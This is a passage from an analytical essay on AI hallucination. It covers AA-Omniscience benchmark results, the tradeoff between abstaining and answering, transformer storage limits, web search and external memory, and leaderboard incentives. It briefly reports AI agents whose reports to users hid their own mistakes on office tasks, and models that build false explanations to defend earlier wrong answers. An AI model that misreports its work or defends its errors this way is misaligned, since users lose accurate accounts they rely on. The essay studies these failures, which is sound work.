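If the tradeoff between errors and right answers were fixed, every new model that made fewer errors would also give fewer right answers. Commercial releases allow a test of this on models far larger than those in the training experiments, although companies change many things at once between releases. The most useful public record is AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that Jackson and colleagues built at the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its results since November 2025 are hard to reconcile with a single tradeoff that applies to all models. They provide much less evidence about how many right answers each model gives up by abstaining.

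### How the benchmark works

At its launch, AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative publications and removed those that were ambiguous or tested knowledge of one document. It discarded, for example, a question about the exact date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation.

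The models have no search engine or other tools. The prompt tells them to reply with just the answer, and adds that admitting they don't know is better than getting it wrong. It doesn't state a penalty for wrong answers, so it gives less guidance than an open rubric.

A second language model grades the replies. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "28.0" is wrong, "25" is partly correct, and "I'm not certain" is an abstention. Another reply might state that the model doesn't know who devised a certain thought experiment but suggest two philosophers, one of them correct. The grader treats that as an abstention too, so it neither penalizes nor credits a hedged guess.

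The benchmark's hallucination rate covers only the questions a model didn't get right, so it has to be converted before it shows how often users would meet an error:

wrong answers per 100 questions = (100 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate at launch, 26%, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly. It therefore gave about 22 wrong answers per hundred questions, more than it got right. GPT-5 answered 39% correctly with a rate of 81%, or 49 wrong answers per hundred. Where only accuracy and net score are available, subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the number of wrong answers per hundred.

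### Changes to the grader and the questions

Scores from different dates aren't strictly comparable because Artificial Analysis has changed the grader twice. It replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash in the first half of 2026, then switched to GPT-5.6 Luna on August 6, 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the second change moved most models by less than a point on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of many tests of general ability. Scores on AA-Omniscience alone could have shifted by several points without moving that average much.

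Artificial Analysis changed the questions in October 2026. It removed those that had become too easy and the 600 that had been public since the launch, which developers could have trained on. It also added new questions and corrected faulty ones. The new edition, v1.1, has 3,000 questions, and most models score lower on it than on the original set.

The table lists the leaders at four dates. The launch figures come from Jackson and colleagues' paper, the April and September figures from the benchmark's results page, and the last row from the current Artificial Analysis ranking.

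| | Highest net score | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus, 5 | Grok 4 and GPT-5, 39% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Grok 4.20, 17% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
| v1.1, late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% | Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon, 4% |

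At launch, only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. This result makes the models look slightly worse than they were, because Jackson and colleagues had tried the questions on existing models to make sure the set was hard enough. That put those models at a disadvantage against later ones with the same knowledge. This disadvantage probably explains little of the rise in the best net score from 5 to 44 on the same questions.

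### Fewer errors, about as many right answers

The clearest case is a pair of Google models. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* reported that Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of any model so far but a hallucination rate of 88%. The model also answered nearly every SimpleQA question in Kalai and colleagues' experiment. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, the later Gemini 3.1 Pro had a hallucination rate 38 points lower, or about 50%.

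Results from March and April 2026, on the original questions, allow a closer comparison. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| | Accuracy | Net score | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 16 | 40% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 33 | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 6% |

Two models can give about the same number of right answers but very different numbers of wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 18 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, and only one fewer right answer. If Gemini 3 Pro had skipped as many questions as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but at random, it would have kept about 45 right answers instead of 55. GPT-5.5, from another company, had nearly the same accuracy as Gemini 3.1 Pro but gave 15 more wrong answers.

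These results could mean that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at recognizing its errors, or that it knew more. Gemini 3 Pro answered almost everything, so its 56% is close to the most it could get right. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same knowledge, it must have chosen very well when to abstain. Its confidence signal would need an AUROC of roughly 0.9, assuming, as in the earlier estimates, that confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. But if it knew more and could have got 60% right by answering everything, an AUROC of 0.81 would be enough to produce the same results, and that is within the range that Yona and colleagues found for older models.

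OpenAI's Terra models changed even more. These accuracies and hallucination rates come from a table of AA-Omniscience results compiled by the AI company Suprmind, and the other columns are calculated from them.

| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42.3% | 89.4% | 52% | −9 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 47.6% | 34.5% | 18% | 30 |

The newer model gave about five more right answers per hundred questions and 34 fewer wrong ones. A model can't get more questions right by abstaining more, so greater caution alone doesn't explain the change. If the two results come from different editions of the benchmark, the comparison probably understates the gain in accuracy, because v1.1 is harder.

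Errors fell by about two thirds, a reduction similar to the one Wei and colleagues achieved with a three-way reward in a small Llama model. A change in OpenAI's training rewards is therefore a plausible explanation, but the scores can't confirm it. They also don't show whether GPT-6.1 Terra has a better confidence signal. To produce these scores, the signal would need an AUROC of about 0.92 if the model could get 50% of questions right when forced to answer them all, but only 0.75 if it could get 60% right.

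Size alone probably doesn't explain these reductions. Among open models, whose sizes are public, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. At launch, for instance, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a hallucination rate of 51% and a better net score than larger models in the Kimi K2 family.

### Models that answer more often

Other releases look much more like movement along a tradeoff curve. Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, attempted 93.4% of the original questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured its accuracy at 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, and its hallucination rate at 72.6%, up from 63.6%. Wrong answers rose from 22.0 to 23.8 per hundred questions.

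Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones than Fable 5, so their net scores were level. The same would happen if Fable 5 answered a few more questions on which it was about half sure. Anthropic reported the same pattern for Mythos 5.1 in its system card. Net score is a poor guide to such changes, because answers with a 50% chance of being right don't alter it on average. A user who wants as many right answers as possible would prefer Fable 5.1, while one who has to act on the answers without checking them would prefer Fable 5.

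xAI's Grok models may be another example. In Suprmind's table, both accuracy and the hallucination rate rose from Grok 4.20 to Grok 4.3. Grok 4.20 had been the most cautious of the well-known models in April, and it seems to have paid for this. Its rate was 17%, but its net score was no higher than the 20 points of GPT-5.5, which was third in the ranking. Both can be true only if its accuracy was about 32% or lower.

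A rising hallucination rate can also accompany a real improvement. The Decoder described factual accuracy as a weak spot of Claude Opus 5 because its rate was 50%, 14 points higher than Opus 4.8's. But its net score also rose by 7 points, which is possible only if it gave more right answers. Suppose Opus 4.8 got 50 of every 100 questions right. It would then have got 18 of the other 50 wrong, for a net score of 32. To reach 39 with a rate of 50%, Opus 5 would have to get about 59 right and 20 wrong, which is nine more right answers and only two more errors.

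Claude Fable 5.2 shows even more clearly why the hallucination rate is misleading. With 79% accuracy and a net score of 67 on v1.1, it gets about 12 questions in a hundred wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, more than twice that of Claude 4.5 Haiku at launch, even though Haiku gave almost twice as many wrong answers on easier questions. Fable 5.1 got 24 in a hundred wrong on the original set, so errors seem to have fallen by about half while accuracy rose by 12 points. The exact gain is uncertain because the questions changed.

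Letting Fable 5.2 reason for longer appears to help slightly. Artificial Analysis lists it at three effort settings, which control how much it writes before answering.

| Claude Fable 5.2 on v1.1 | Accuracy | Net score | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | 77% | 64 | 13% |
| extra high | 78% | 65 | 13% |
| maximum | 79% | 67 | 12% |

Some studies that Yona and colleagues cite found that reasoning made models hallucinate more. Here, extra reasoning adds right answers without adding wrong ones, although rounding could account for much of a difference this small. GPT-6 Astra showed no such benefit in September, when its net score was 44 at high effort and 43 at extra high.

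The results for the Fable models also include some answers from other models. Anthropic redirects requests that its safety filters flag to another model, and when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions.

### What Gemini 4 may be withholding

Yona and colleagues, writing in May 2026, found no model that combined very few errors with high accuracy. The April results show the same pattern. Grok 4.20 had few errors but low accuracy, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest net score, still gave 22 wrong answers per hundred questions.

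Google's Gemini 4 models have since come much closer. Gemini 4 Argon has an accuracy of 48.3% and a hallucination rate of 4.3% in Suprmind's table, and the current Artificial Analysis ranking also lists its hallucination rate at 4%. That is about 48 right answers, 2 wrong ones and 50 abstentions or partly correct answers per hundred questions. When Argon commits to an answer, it is right about 96% of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon has a similarly low hallucination rate at its medium effort setting.

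Whether this fills the empty region depends on how much accuracy is required. Fable 5.2 gets about 31 more questions right than Argon and 10 more wrong, so Argon is the better choice only if an error does more harm than about three right answers do good. No model yet combines Fable's accuracy with Argon's low error rate. A model that got 75% right and 5% wrong would have a net score of 70 and lead the ranking.

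Argon's published scores don't show how many right answers it would have given if it hadn't abstained, so they can't test the conjecture by Yona and colleagues. Argon may have had no useful knowledge about nearly all of the questions it skipped, in which case abstaining avoided errors and lost almost no right answers. Or, as the conjecture predicts, it may have been able to answer many of them correctly but withheld those answers because it couldn't tell them from its wrong ones.

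The next table covers several possibilities, again using the two bell curves. The last column is the AUROC that Argon's confidence signal would need to produce its actual results.

| Accuracy if Argon had to answer everything | Right answers withheld per 100 questions | AUROC needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.99 |
| 60% | 12 | 0.96 |
| 70% | 22 | 0.92 |
| 79% (the accuracy of Fable 5.2) | 31 | 0.86 |

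Even in the bottom row, where Argon would discard nearly 40% of its right answers, its signal would have to be slightly better than the 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found in studies from 2025 and earlier. Unless Argon stores considerably more facts than Fable 5.2, it must be better than those older models at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. This is the best evidence from released models that the range isn't a permanent limit.

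This isn't conclusive, because AUROC depends on the questions as well as the model. In Cheang and colleagues' small models, errors about unfamiliar people were much easier to detect than errors based on a real association. If most of the questions Argon misses are about unfamiliar subjects, a high AUROC on AA-Omniscience wouldn't carry over to more familiar ones. The bell curves are also only an approximation.

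A simple, direct test would be to ask Argon the same questions again and forbid it to abstain, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini. The result would show which row of the table is closest to the truth. Asking for a confidence score with each answer would also let researchers trace the whole tradeoff curve instead of a single point.

### Whether other skills declined

The released models show no sign that reducing hallucination has weakened their reasoning or coding or made them too cautious. At launch, Jackson and colleagues found that models with stronger general abilities weren't consistently more factually reliable. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on general tests but hallucinated often, while Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than many models with stronger general abilities.

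Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 48 for Gemini 3 Pro, and led six of its ten categories, including coding and scientific reasoning. *Gemini Takes the Lead* also lists top results on tests of abstract puzzles, graduate-level science and web research. The index includes AA-Omniscience, so a lower hallucination rate by itself raises the score. But with the current index's weights, a 38-point fall in that rate would add only about 2 points, so most of the 9-point gain would come from other skills.

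The same is true of GPT-6 Astra, which had half the hallucination rate of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Estimates of its overall gain vary, partly because the tests in the index changed more than once that month. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* describes similar performance for the two models. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra 4 points ahead on September 4 and 6 points ahead on September 9. Halving a hallucination rate can lower it by at most 50 percentage points, which would add at most 2.5 points to the index score, so the 6-point lead must include gains elsewhere.

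OpenAI's results make excessive caution look even less likely. *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. A model that had learned to give up whenever it was unsure would do badly on such a test.

Astra also hallucinated less without writing more. It used fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index, though it cost about 60% more to run at maximum effort because OpenAI charges more per token. This suggests that long chains of reasoning aren't the only way to reduce errors, but the higher price could also reflect a larger model that does more computation per token.

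In December 2026, Artificial Analysis tested AI agents on 52 tasks in web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, and the best scored 98%. GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 4 Argon were among five models that lost no points through mistakes in operating the browser. Their readiness to abstain on obscure facts evidently didn't stop them from carrying out long tasks.

None of these comparisons rules out the possibility that training against hallucination reduces capability. Each company improved many things at once, so a larger gain from better data or more computation could hide a loss in reasoning. Chen and colleagues changed only the reward, so their experiments are better evidence on this point, though their models were much smaller. The released models do show that other improvements have outweighed any such loss at the frontier.

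### What is known about how the rates fell

The companies' accounts give little help in choosing among the explanations. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra attributes the model as a whole to years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, so readers can't tell from it which of the three halved the hallucination rate.

Lundy reports in *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* that Google was still pretraining Gemini 4 when it first mentioned the model in public. Gemini 4 is therefore not an older model with new post-training, and its low hallucination rate could come from better pretraining data, a larger network, different rewards or a combination of these.

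Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro would make a better natural experiment if we knew that Google had used the same pretrained model for both. Their nearly identical accuracy and unchanged price are consistent with this but don't establish it. The size of Gemini 3 Pro is also unknown. Artificial Analysis suggested that it might be much larger than its competitors, based on its accuracy on AA-Omniscience, which tends to rise with model size. Because that estimate was inferred from the model's accuracy, it can't serve as independent evidence about what made the model accurate.

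The pattern closely resembles the results of the controlled experiments, so it is reasonable to credit post-training with part of the decline, though how much is unknown. A company could settle this by testing one pretrained model on AA-Omniscience before and after the training stages that target hallucination, with and without permission to abstain, and publishing the results.

### How far the results extend

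The questions in AA-Omniscience are all in English, each answer is a short name, date or number, and many of the sources are American or British. A model that abstains well on these questions may still invent details when writing a biography, where it isn't asked about each fact separately. GPT-5 wrote the questions, so their wording may suit OpenAI's models slightly better than others.

The most reliable model also varied by subject, which the overall scores don't show. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

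Every model's prompt also states that it is better to admit ignorance than to be wrong, and a model could achieve a low rate of wrong answers by following that instruction closely. Chatbot users rarely include such an instruction. In Moon's experiments with small models, the wording of the prompt drastically changed how often they abstained, so Argon's rate of 2 wrong answers per hundred questions may not hold when the instruction is missing.

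Finally, the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model describes its own work accurately. In the December test of office tasks, the agents lost most of their points by misreading values on the screen, and their reports to the user usually didn't reveal these mistakes.

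## Whether the transformer design is the cause, and what search and external memory change

AA-Omniscience gives models no search engine, so they must answer from what is stored in their weights. Nearly all current models are transformers, and some researchers blame that design for hallucination. They argue that a transformer can store only a limited number of facts, that each layer can pass on only a limited amount of information, and that the model can't revise a word after generating it.

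Limits on storage and the number of layers can explain why a model lacks an answer, but not why it makes one up. Sticking with what it has already written does push a model towards false statements, though training can counteract much of this without changing the design.

### How many facts fit in a model

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. The researchers picked the facts at random, so a model couldn't guess them from a pattern and had to store them. They could then calculate how many bits a model must hold to reproduce the facts as accurately as it did. With enough training, models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter.

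In their biographies, a birth date is one of 67,200 possibilities, so storing it takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. The person's other details take another 32. The model also has to record which of 160 million possible names belong to people in the data, and this takes about 5 bits per person. A biography therefore needs about 53 bits, so a model with 100 million parameters, which can hold 200 million bits, can store nearly 4 million biographies.

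Only about a tenth of that storage records which people are in the data, so even a model at capacity can store what it needs to decline questions about everyone else. Limited storage means that some facts will be missing from the model, but training determines whether it guesses or abstains when asked about them.

Other estimates differ because they measure different things. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random strings and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. That figure covers everything a model retains about the strings, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a user can retrieve by asking. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter in the small transformers it tested.

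Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much less optimistic calculation by Lu and colleagues, who found that storing every fact in the Wikidata database would take about a trillion parameters and 100 training passes over the facts.

Developers can add a lot of knowledge to a model by changing its training data, without changing its design. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only half as much when each appeared 100 times. When useless text made up seven eighths of the training data, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a source label such as "wikipedia.org" in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

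Limited storage also doesn't explain why models get strangers' birthdays wrong. A day of the year takes about 8.5 bits, so the birthdays of 8 billion people come to 68 billion bits, not counting the names. At 2 bits per parameter, that would fill 34 billion parameters, less than a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B. Models get these dates wrong because most of them appear rarely or never in their training text.

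Different versions of the transformer share this limit. Allen-Zhu and Li compared the GPT-2, Llama and Mistral designs, and also removed some or all of the feed-forward layers, which make up much of a normal transformer. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, every version stored close to 2 bits per parameter. With 100 appearances, GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as much as Llama and Mistral.

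### Combining two facts in one step

A model may have both facts it needs and still fail to combine them. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) gives an example in which a prompt states that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas Chopin was born on April 15, 1771. A model asked for the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father got it wrong. Mathematicians call this function composition, because the output of one function (father of) becomes the input of another (birthday of).

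Peng and colleagues prove that a single transformer layer can't do this reliably when the lists of facts are long. Each of the layer's "attention heads" takes a weighted average of information from the tokens in the text and passes on a fixed number of values, which together carry too little information for the task.

Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of n people, then the professions of n mothers, and ends by asking for the profession of John's mother. In the proof, three people share this prompt: Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has the question. Grace and Faye may each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Grace only has to send the name of John's mother. Faye can't tell which mother matters, so she has to send her whole list, which takes n log₂ n bits if there are n possible professions.

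An attention layer works under the same restriction. A weighted average is a sum divided by the total weight, and both split into a part from Faye's tokens, a part from Grace's and a part from Xavier's. With H heads that each pass on d numbers of p bits, Faye's part comes to only H(d + 1)p bits. If this is less than n log₂ n, two different lists of professions can produce the same message, and Xavier can't tell them apart. For random lists and questions,

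error rate ≥ [n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p] ÷ (3n log₂ n)

A layer with 32 heads, each passing on 128 numbers of 16 bits, transmits 66,048 bits of Faye's list. The limit then applies to lists longer than about 5,300 entries. With 10,000 entries, the layer must get at least 17% of the questions wrong.

Real models have dozens of layers, however, so one layer can find the mother's name and a later one her profession. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not hold for models with more than one layer. They suspect that deeper models have a similar weakness, but their evidence is a set of examples in which chatbots failed on short lists.

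Step-by-step reasoning also gets around the proof. Once the model has written "John's mother is Helen", it only has to look up Helen. For a long chain of such lookups, Peng and colleagues prove that the number of written steps a layer needs grows at least in proportion to √(n/(Hdp)). This theorem hardly limits models at realistic lengths. For the layer above and a list of a million entries, the square root is only about 4, and the proof multiplies it by a small constant.

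Another of their results applies to transformers with any fixed number of layers. A transformer's computation on a prompt needs very little working memory, and some problems, such as evaluating large logical circuits, are thought to need more. The result depends on widely accepted but unproven assumptions and holds only for inputs above some unknown size.

Replacing the transformer wouldn't necessarily help. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves a similar limit on function composition for one layer of a state-space model, an alternative design that keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token.

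These theorems count any output, including "I don't know", as a failure unless it is the right answer. They show that a layer sometimes can't compute the answer, but they don't rule out abstaining.

### Commitment to earlier words

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has made a simpler argument against models that write one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never get back, an answer of n tokens is right with a probability of

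(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.1% per token, an answer of 2,000 tokens would be right only 14% of the time. Even if a better model made fewer errors per token, a long enough answer would almost always be wrong.

The weak point of this argument is its assumption that a model can never recover from an error. If the model noticed and repaired nine out of ten errors before finishing, the effective error rate would be 0.01% and the answer would be right 82% of the time. Errors also aren't spread evenly across tokens, since few occur in the middle of a common phrase. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the hardest FrontierMath problems, which take long chains of reasoning, would be hard to explain if errors only accumulated.

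Models do sometimes defend their earlier mistakes, though. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out. The questions were whether a number was prime, whether a senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. More than 95% of the time, the models began with "Yes" or "No" and explained afterwards.

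GPT-4, for example, answered that 9,677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745 (which is actually 9,685). When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, it correctly answered no. Across the three sets of questions, GPT-4 identified 87% of its false explanations as false when shown them in a new conversation, and ChatGPT identified 67%. These hallucinations therefore didn't come from missing knowledge. Zhang and colleagues think the models produced false explanations because these were consistent with the answers they had already given.

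*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that each word in the text strengthens the model's associations with certain continuations, so an early error makes related errors more likely.

GPT-4 got only 17% of the questions right and ChatGPT 40%, but these scores are a poor measure of ability because the right answer was always "yes" for the prime numbers and always "no" for the senators and flights. A model that tended to give one answer could score very badly for that reason alone, a problem the recognition rates don't have.

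Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed all the errors about senators and cut the error rate to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers included a false claim that it could identify as false when asked about it separately. Zhang and colleagues suggested training models on examples in which a wrong solution is followed by a statement that it was wrong and then a correct solution. Today's reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, so they don't have to give the answer in the first word.

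Written reasoning has helped in medicine too. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) found that it significantly reduced hallucinations in 86% of comparisons, which the researchers credit to the model being able to check itself. Their definition of hallucination includes faulty logic, which reasoning is well suited to fix. In *AbstentionBench*, by contrast, reasoning training made models worse at declining questions that have no answer. Reasoning can help a model work out that 13 isn't a factor of 9,677, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as someone's birthday.

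### What search adds

A search tool can supply that birthday if someone has published it. The model writes a query, software returns pages or extracts from them, and the model continues with this text added to its input. Software can also fetch documents before the model starts writing, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

On short factual questions, web search greatly improves accuracy. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-thinking got 55% of SimpleQA right from memory and 95% right with web search. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are thought to be faulty, so there is little room left to improve. Search shifts the whole tradeoff curve here, because the model gives far more right answers and far fewer wrong ones.

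Fan and colleagues built a harder benchmark, HalluHard, to see which hallucinations remain when models can search. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test has to cite sources for its factual claims. An automated judge looks up the sources, reads the full text where it can, and counts a claim as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or doesn't support the claim. For programming questions, it instead counts responses that use a package or function that doesn't exist.

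The paper tested two models both with and without search. The figures are percentages of claims, or of responses for programming.

| | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

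Search cut the average hallucination rate by about 16 points for GPT-5.2-thinking and halved it for Claude Opus 4.5. The rate rose by two or three points for GPT-5.2-thinking in law and for Claude in programming, though this may be chance. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several newer models, so these figures reflect the state of the art in early 2026.

A claim can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it, so these rates don't measure how often the models' statements are false. A model without search also has to cite from memory, which is harder than answering from memory. The judge makes mistakes too. It agreed with human annotators on 88% of verdicts about whether a source supported a claim, while two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%.

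On research questions, search reduced the share of claims with faulty references from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 39% to 7% for Claude. But even with search, 46% of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims and 23% of Claude's cited an acceptable source that didn't support them. One claim about SimpleQA, for example, cited the right paper but described the benchmark's questions as time-sensitive, although the paper's criteria exclude questions whose answers change over time.

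Part of the cause is that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. They could identify the right paper without being able to read it, then fill in the details. Claude also cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2-thinking cited more research papers, which may explain much of the difference between them. A tool that could open PDFs would fix the access problem without changing the transformer, but the model would still have to stick to what it had read.

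Search also doesn't stop a model from building on its own errors. In the three subjects that required citations, hallucination rates tended to rise over the conversation, and 3% to 20% of the wrong references in a model's first reply reappeared later. In programming, the rates fell, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower.

When a model using search cites a page, its errors are much easier to catch because a reader can check whether the page supports the claim.

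### Deciding when to search

A model with a search tool still has to estimate whether it can answer correctly without searching. Errors in that estimate do much less harm when search is available, because a model that has low confidence in a correct answer can look it up instead of withholding it.

The simulation by Yona and colleagues can illustrate the difference. A model would get 75 of 100 questions right from memory, but it states only its most confident answers, which limits its errors to 5. Suppose it now searches for answers to the remaining questions instead of abstaining, and gets 95% of those right, the rate GPT-5-thinking reached on SimpleQA.

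| AUROC of the confidence signal | Right if it abstains when unsure | Right if it searches when unsure | Wrong if it searches | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 36 | 92 | 8 | 59 |
| 0.85 | 54 | 93 | 7 | 41 |
| 0.95 | 71 | 94 | 6 | 24 |
| (searches every time) | – | 95 | 5 | 100 |

If the model can only abstain when unsure, it gives 35 fewer right answers with a weak signal of what it knows than with a strong one. If it can search instead, the weak signal leads to only 2 fewer right answers, but the model wastes computation on 35 extra searches.

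The result depends heavily on how good the search is. Doubtful questions tend to be obscure, so a 95% search success rate is optimistic. If only 70% of searches led to the right answer and the model always answered, the model with the weakest signal would get 77 right and 23 wrong, hardly better than answering everything from memory. The model therefore also has to detect when the pages it found are not enough to answer the question, and abstain.

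A model won't look up an answer when its confidence is high, even if that confidence comes from a strong but misleading association, such as the one between Barack Obama and Chicago. Only a rule to search every time would catch the resulting error.

Fan and colleagues found a related problem when they tested models without search on questions about obscure artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models were more likely to decline questions about the invented works than about the real ones. The researchers suggest that real but obscure works leave enough traces in the training data to prompt a guess, but not enough to make it reliable. If models decide when to search in the same way, they will skip the search on the questions where it would help most.

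GPT-5.2 abstained more on these questions when it reasoned first, particularly about the obscure works, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less. More reasoning didn't reliably help on HalluHard either. On its legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46% with no reasoning, 29% with a little, 34% with a medium amount and 26% with a lot. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting.

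The model also has to select reliable pages. Web pages can be out of date, contradict each other or contain another model's hallucinations. If the model repeats a false claim from a page, its answer will be wrong but include a citation.

### What checking costs

Checking an answer thoroughly can take a lot of searching. For each claim, the judge in HalluHard can run up to five rounds of search, typically opening up to two web pages and a PDF in each round. Fan and colleagues' sample of 10 responses contained about 120 claims, or 12 per response, so a typical response could require up to about 60 rounds.

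The search calls for all 10 responses cost about 11 cents, and most of the expense came from the model that read the results. This was cheaper than human labor, since two graduate students took around ten hours to check the same sample. But a company with hundreds of millions of users would pay for this checking on every answer.

Delay may matter more to users. The search rounds for a claim have to run one after another, because each query depends on what the last one found. Software can check many claims at once to shorten the wait, but this doesn't reduce the computation. Retrieved pages also lengthen the text that the model has to process. In a standard transformer, each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so long documents increase the computation needed for every later token.

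### Moving facts out of the weights

Adding search does not change what the model has memorized. A more radical approach is to train a model from the start to keep facts in an external database. Where a fact appears in the training text, the model learns to write a query, and the database supplies the value. The training loss excludes that value, so training does little to make the model memorize it.

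When a fact is missing from an external database, the database can return an explicit "not found", which developers can train the model to report as "I don't know". A network's weights, by contrast, always yield some continuation, plausible or not. Developers can also correct a database entry without retraining the model. However, the model has to form the right query, and a lot of knowledge, such as why a treaty failed, doesn't divide into entries as neatly as birthdays do.

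External stores can also help models combine facts. Peng and colleagues discuss a proposal by Guan and colleagues to connect models to knowledge graphs, which are databases that record relations such as "father of". They call such graphs the right tool for function composition, because a program can follow one link and then the next without error.

Memory layers are a less drastic option. They add a large table of learned entries to the network, and each token uses only a few of them, so the model can store more without much more computation. Allen-Zhu and Li's results for a related design, the mixture of experts, suggest that this is possible. A model with 32 experts used under 9% of its parameters for each token, yet its storage capacity was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model of the same total size. But a memory layer retrieves the closest entries it has, even if none of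 them is right. The model lacks fewer facts, but it still doesn't get the clear signal that a database gives when a fact is missing.

Looped models run the same layers several times before producing each token. The extra passes give a model more steps to find John's mother and then her profession. They add no parameters, so if capacity depends on parameter count, as the storage experiments suggest, looping shouldn't let a model store more facts. Depending on its training, a looped model that had never encountered a stranger's birthday would still have to search, abstain or guess.

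## Whether developers and users will reward abstention

Training a model to abstain means it gives fewer correct answers, so a company needs a reason to do it. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers doesn't provide one. Since late 2025, however, some leaderboards have penalized wrong answers, and courts have held companies responsible for their models' output. What ordinary users reward is less clear.

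### What a guess is worth on the Intelligence Index

In version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, from June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 8%. Non-hallucination, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate, had a weight of 4%. In version 5.0.1, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the weights are 10% and 5%. If A is the share of questions a model gets right and W the share it gets wrong, the newer weights give it

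index points = 10A + 5[1 − W/(1 − A)]

A wrong guess raises W and lowers the score, while a right guess raises A but also shrinks the denominator of the hallucination rate, so the same number of errors gives a higher rate. The table shows how one more guess per hundred questions would change the results of four models, calculated from their published figures.

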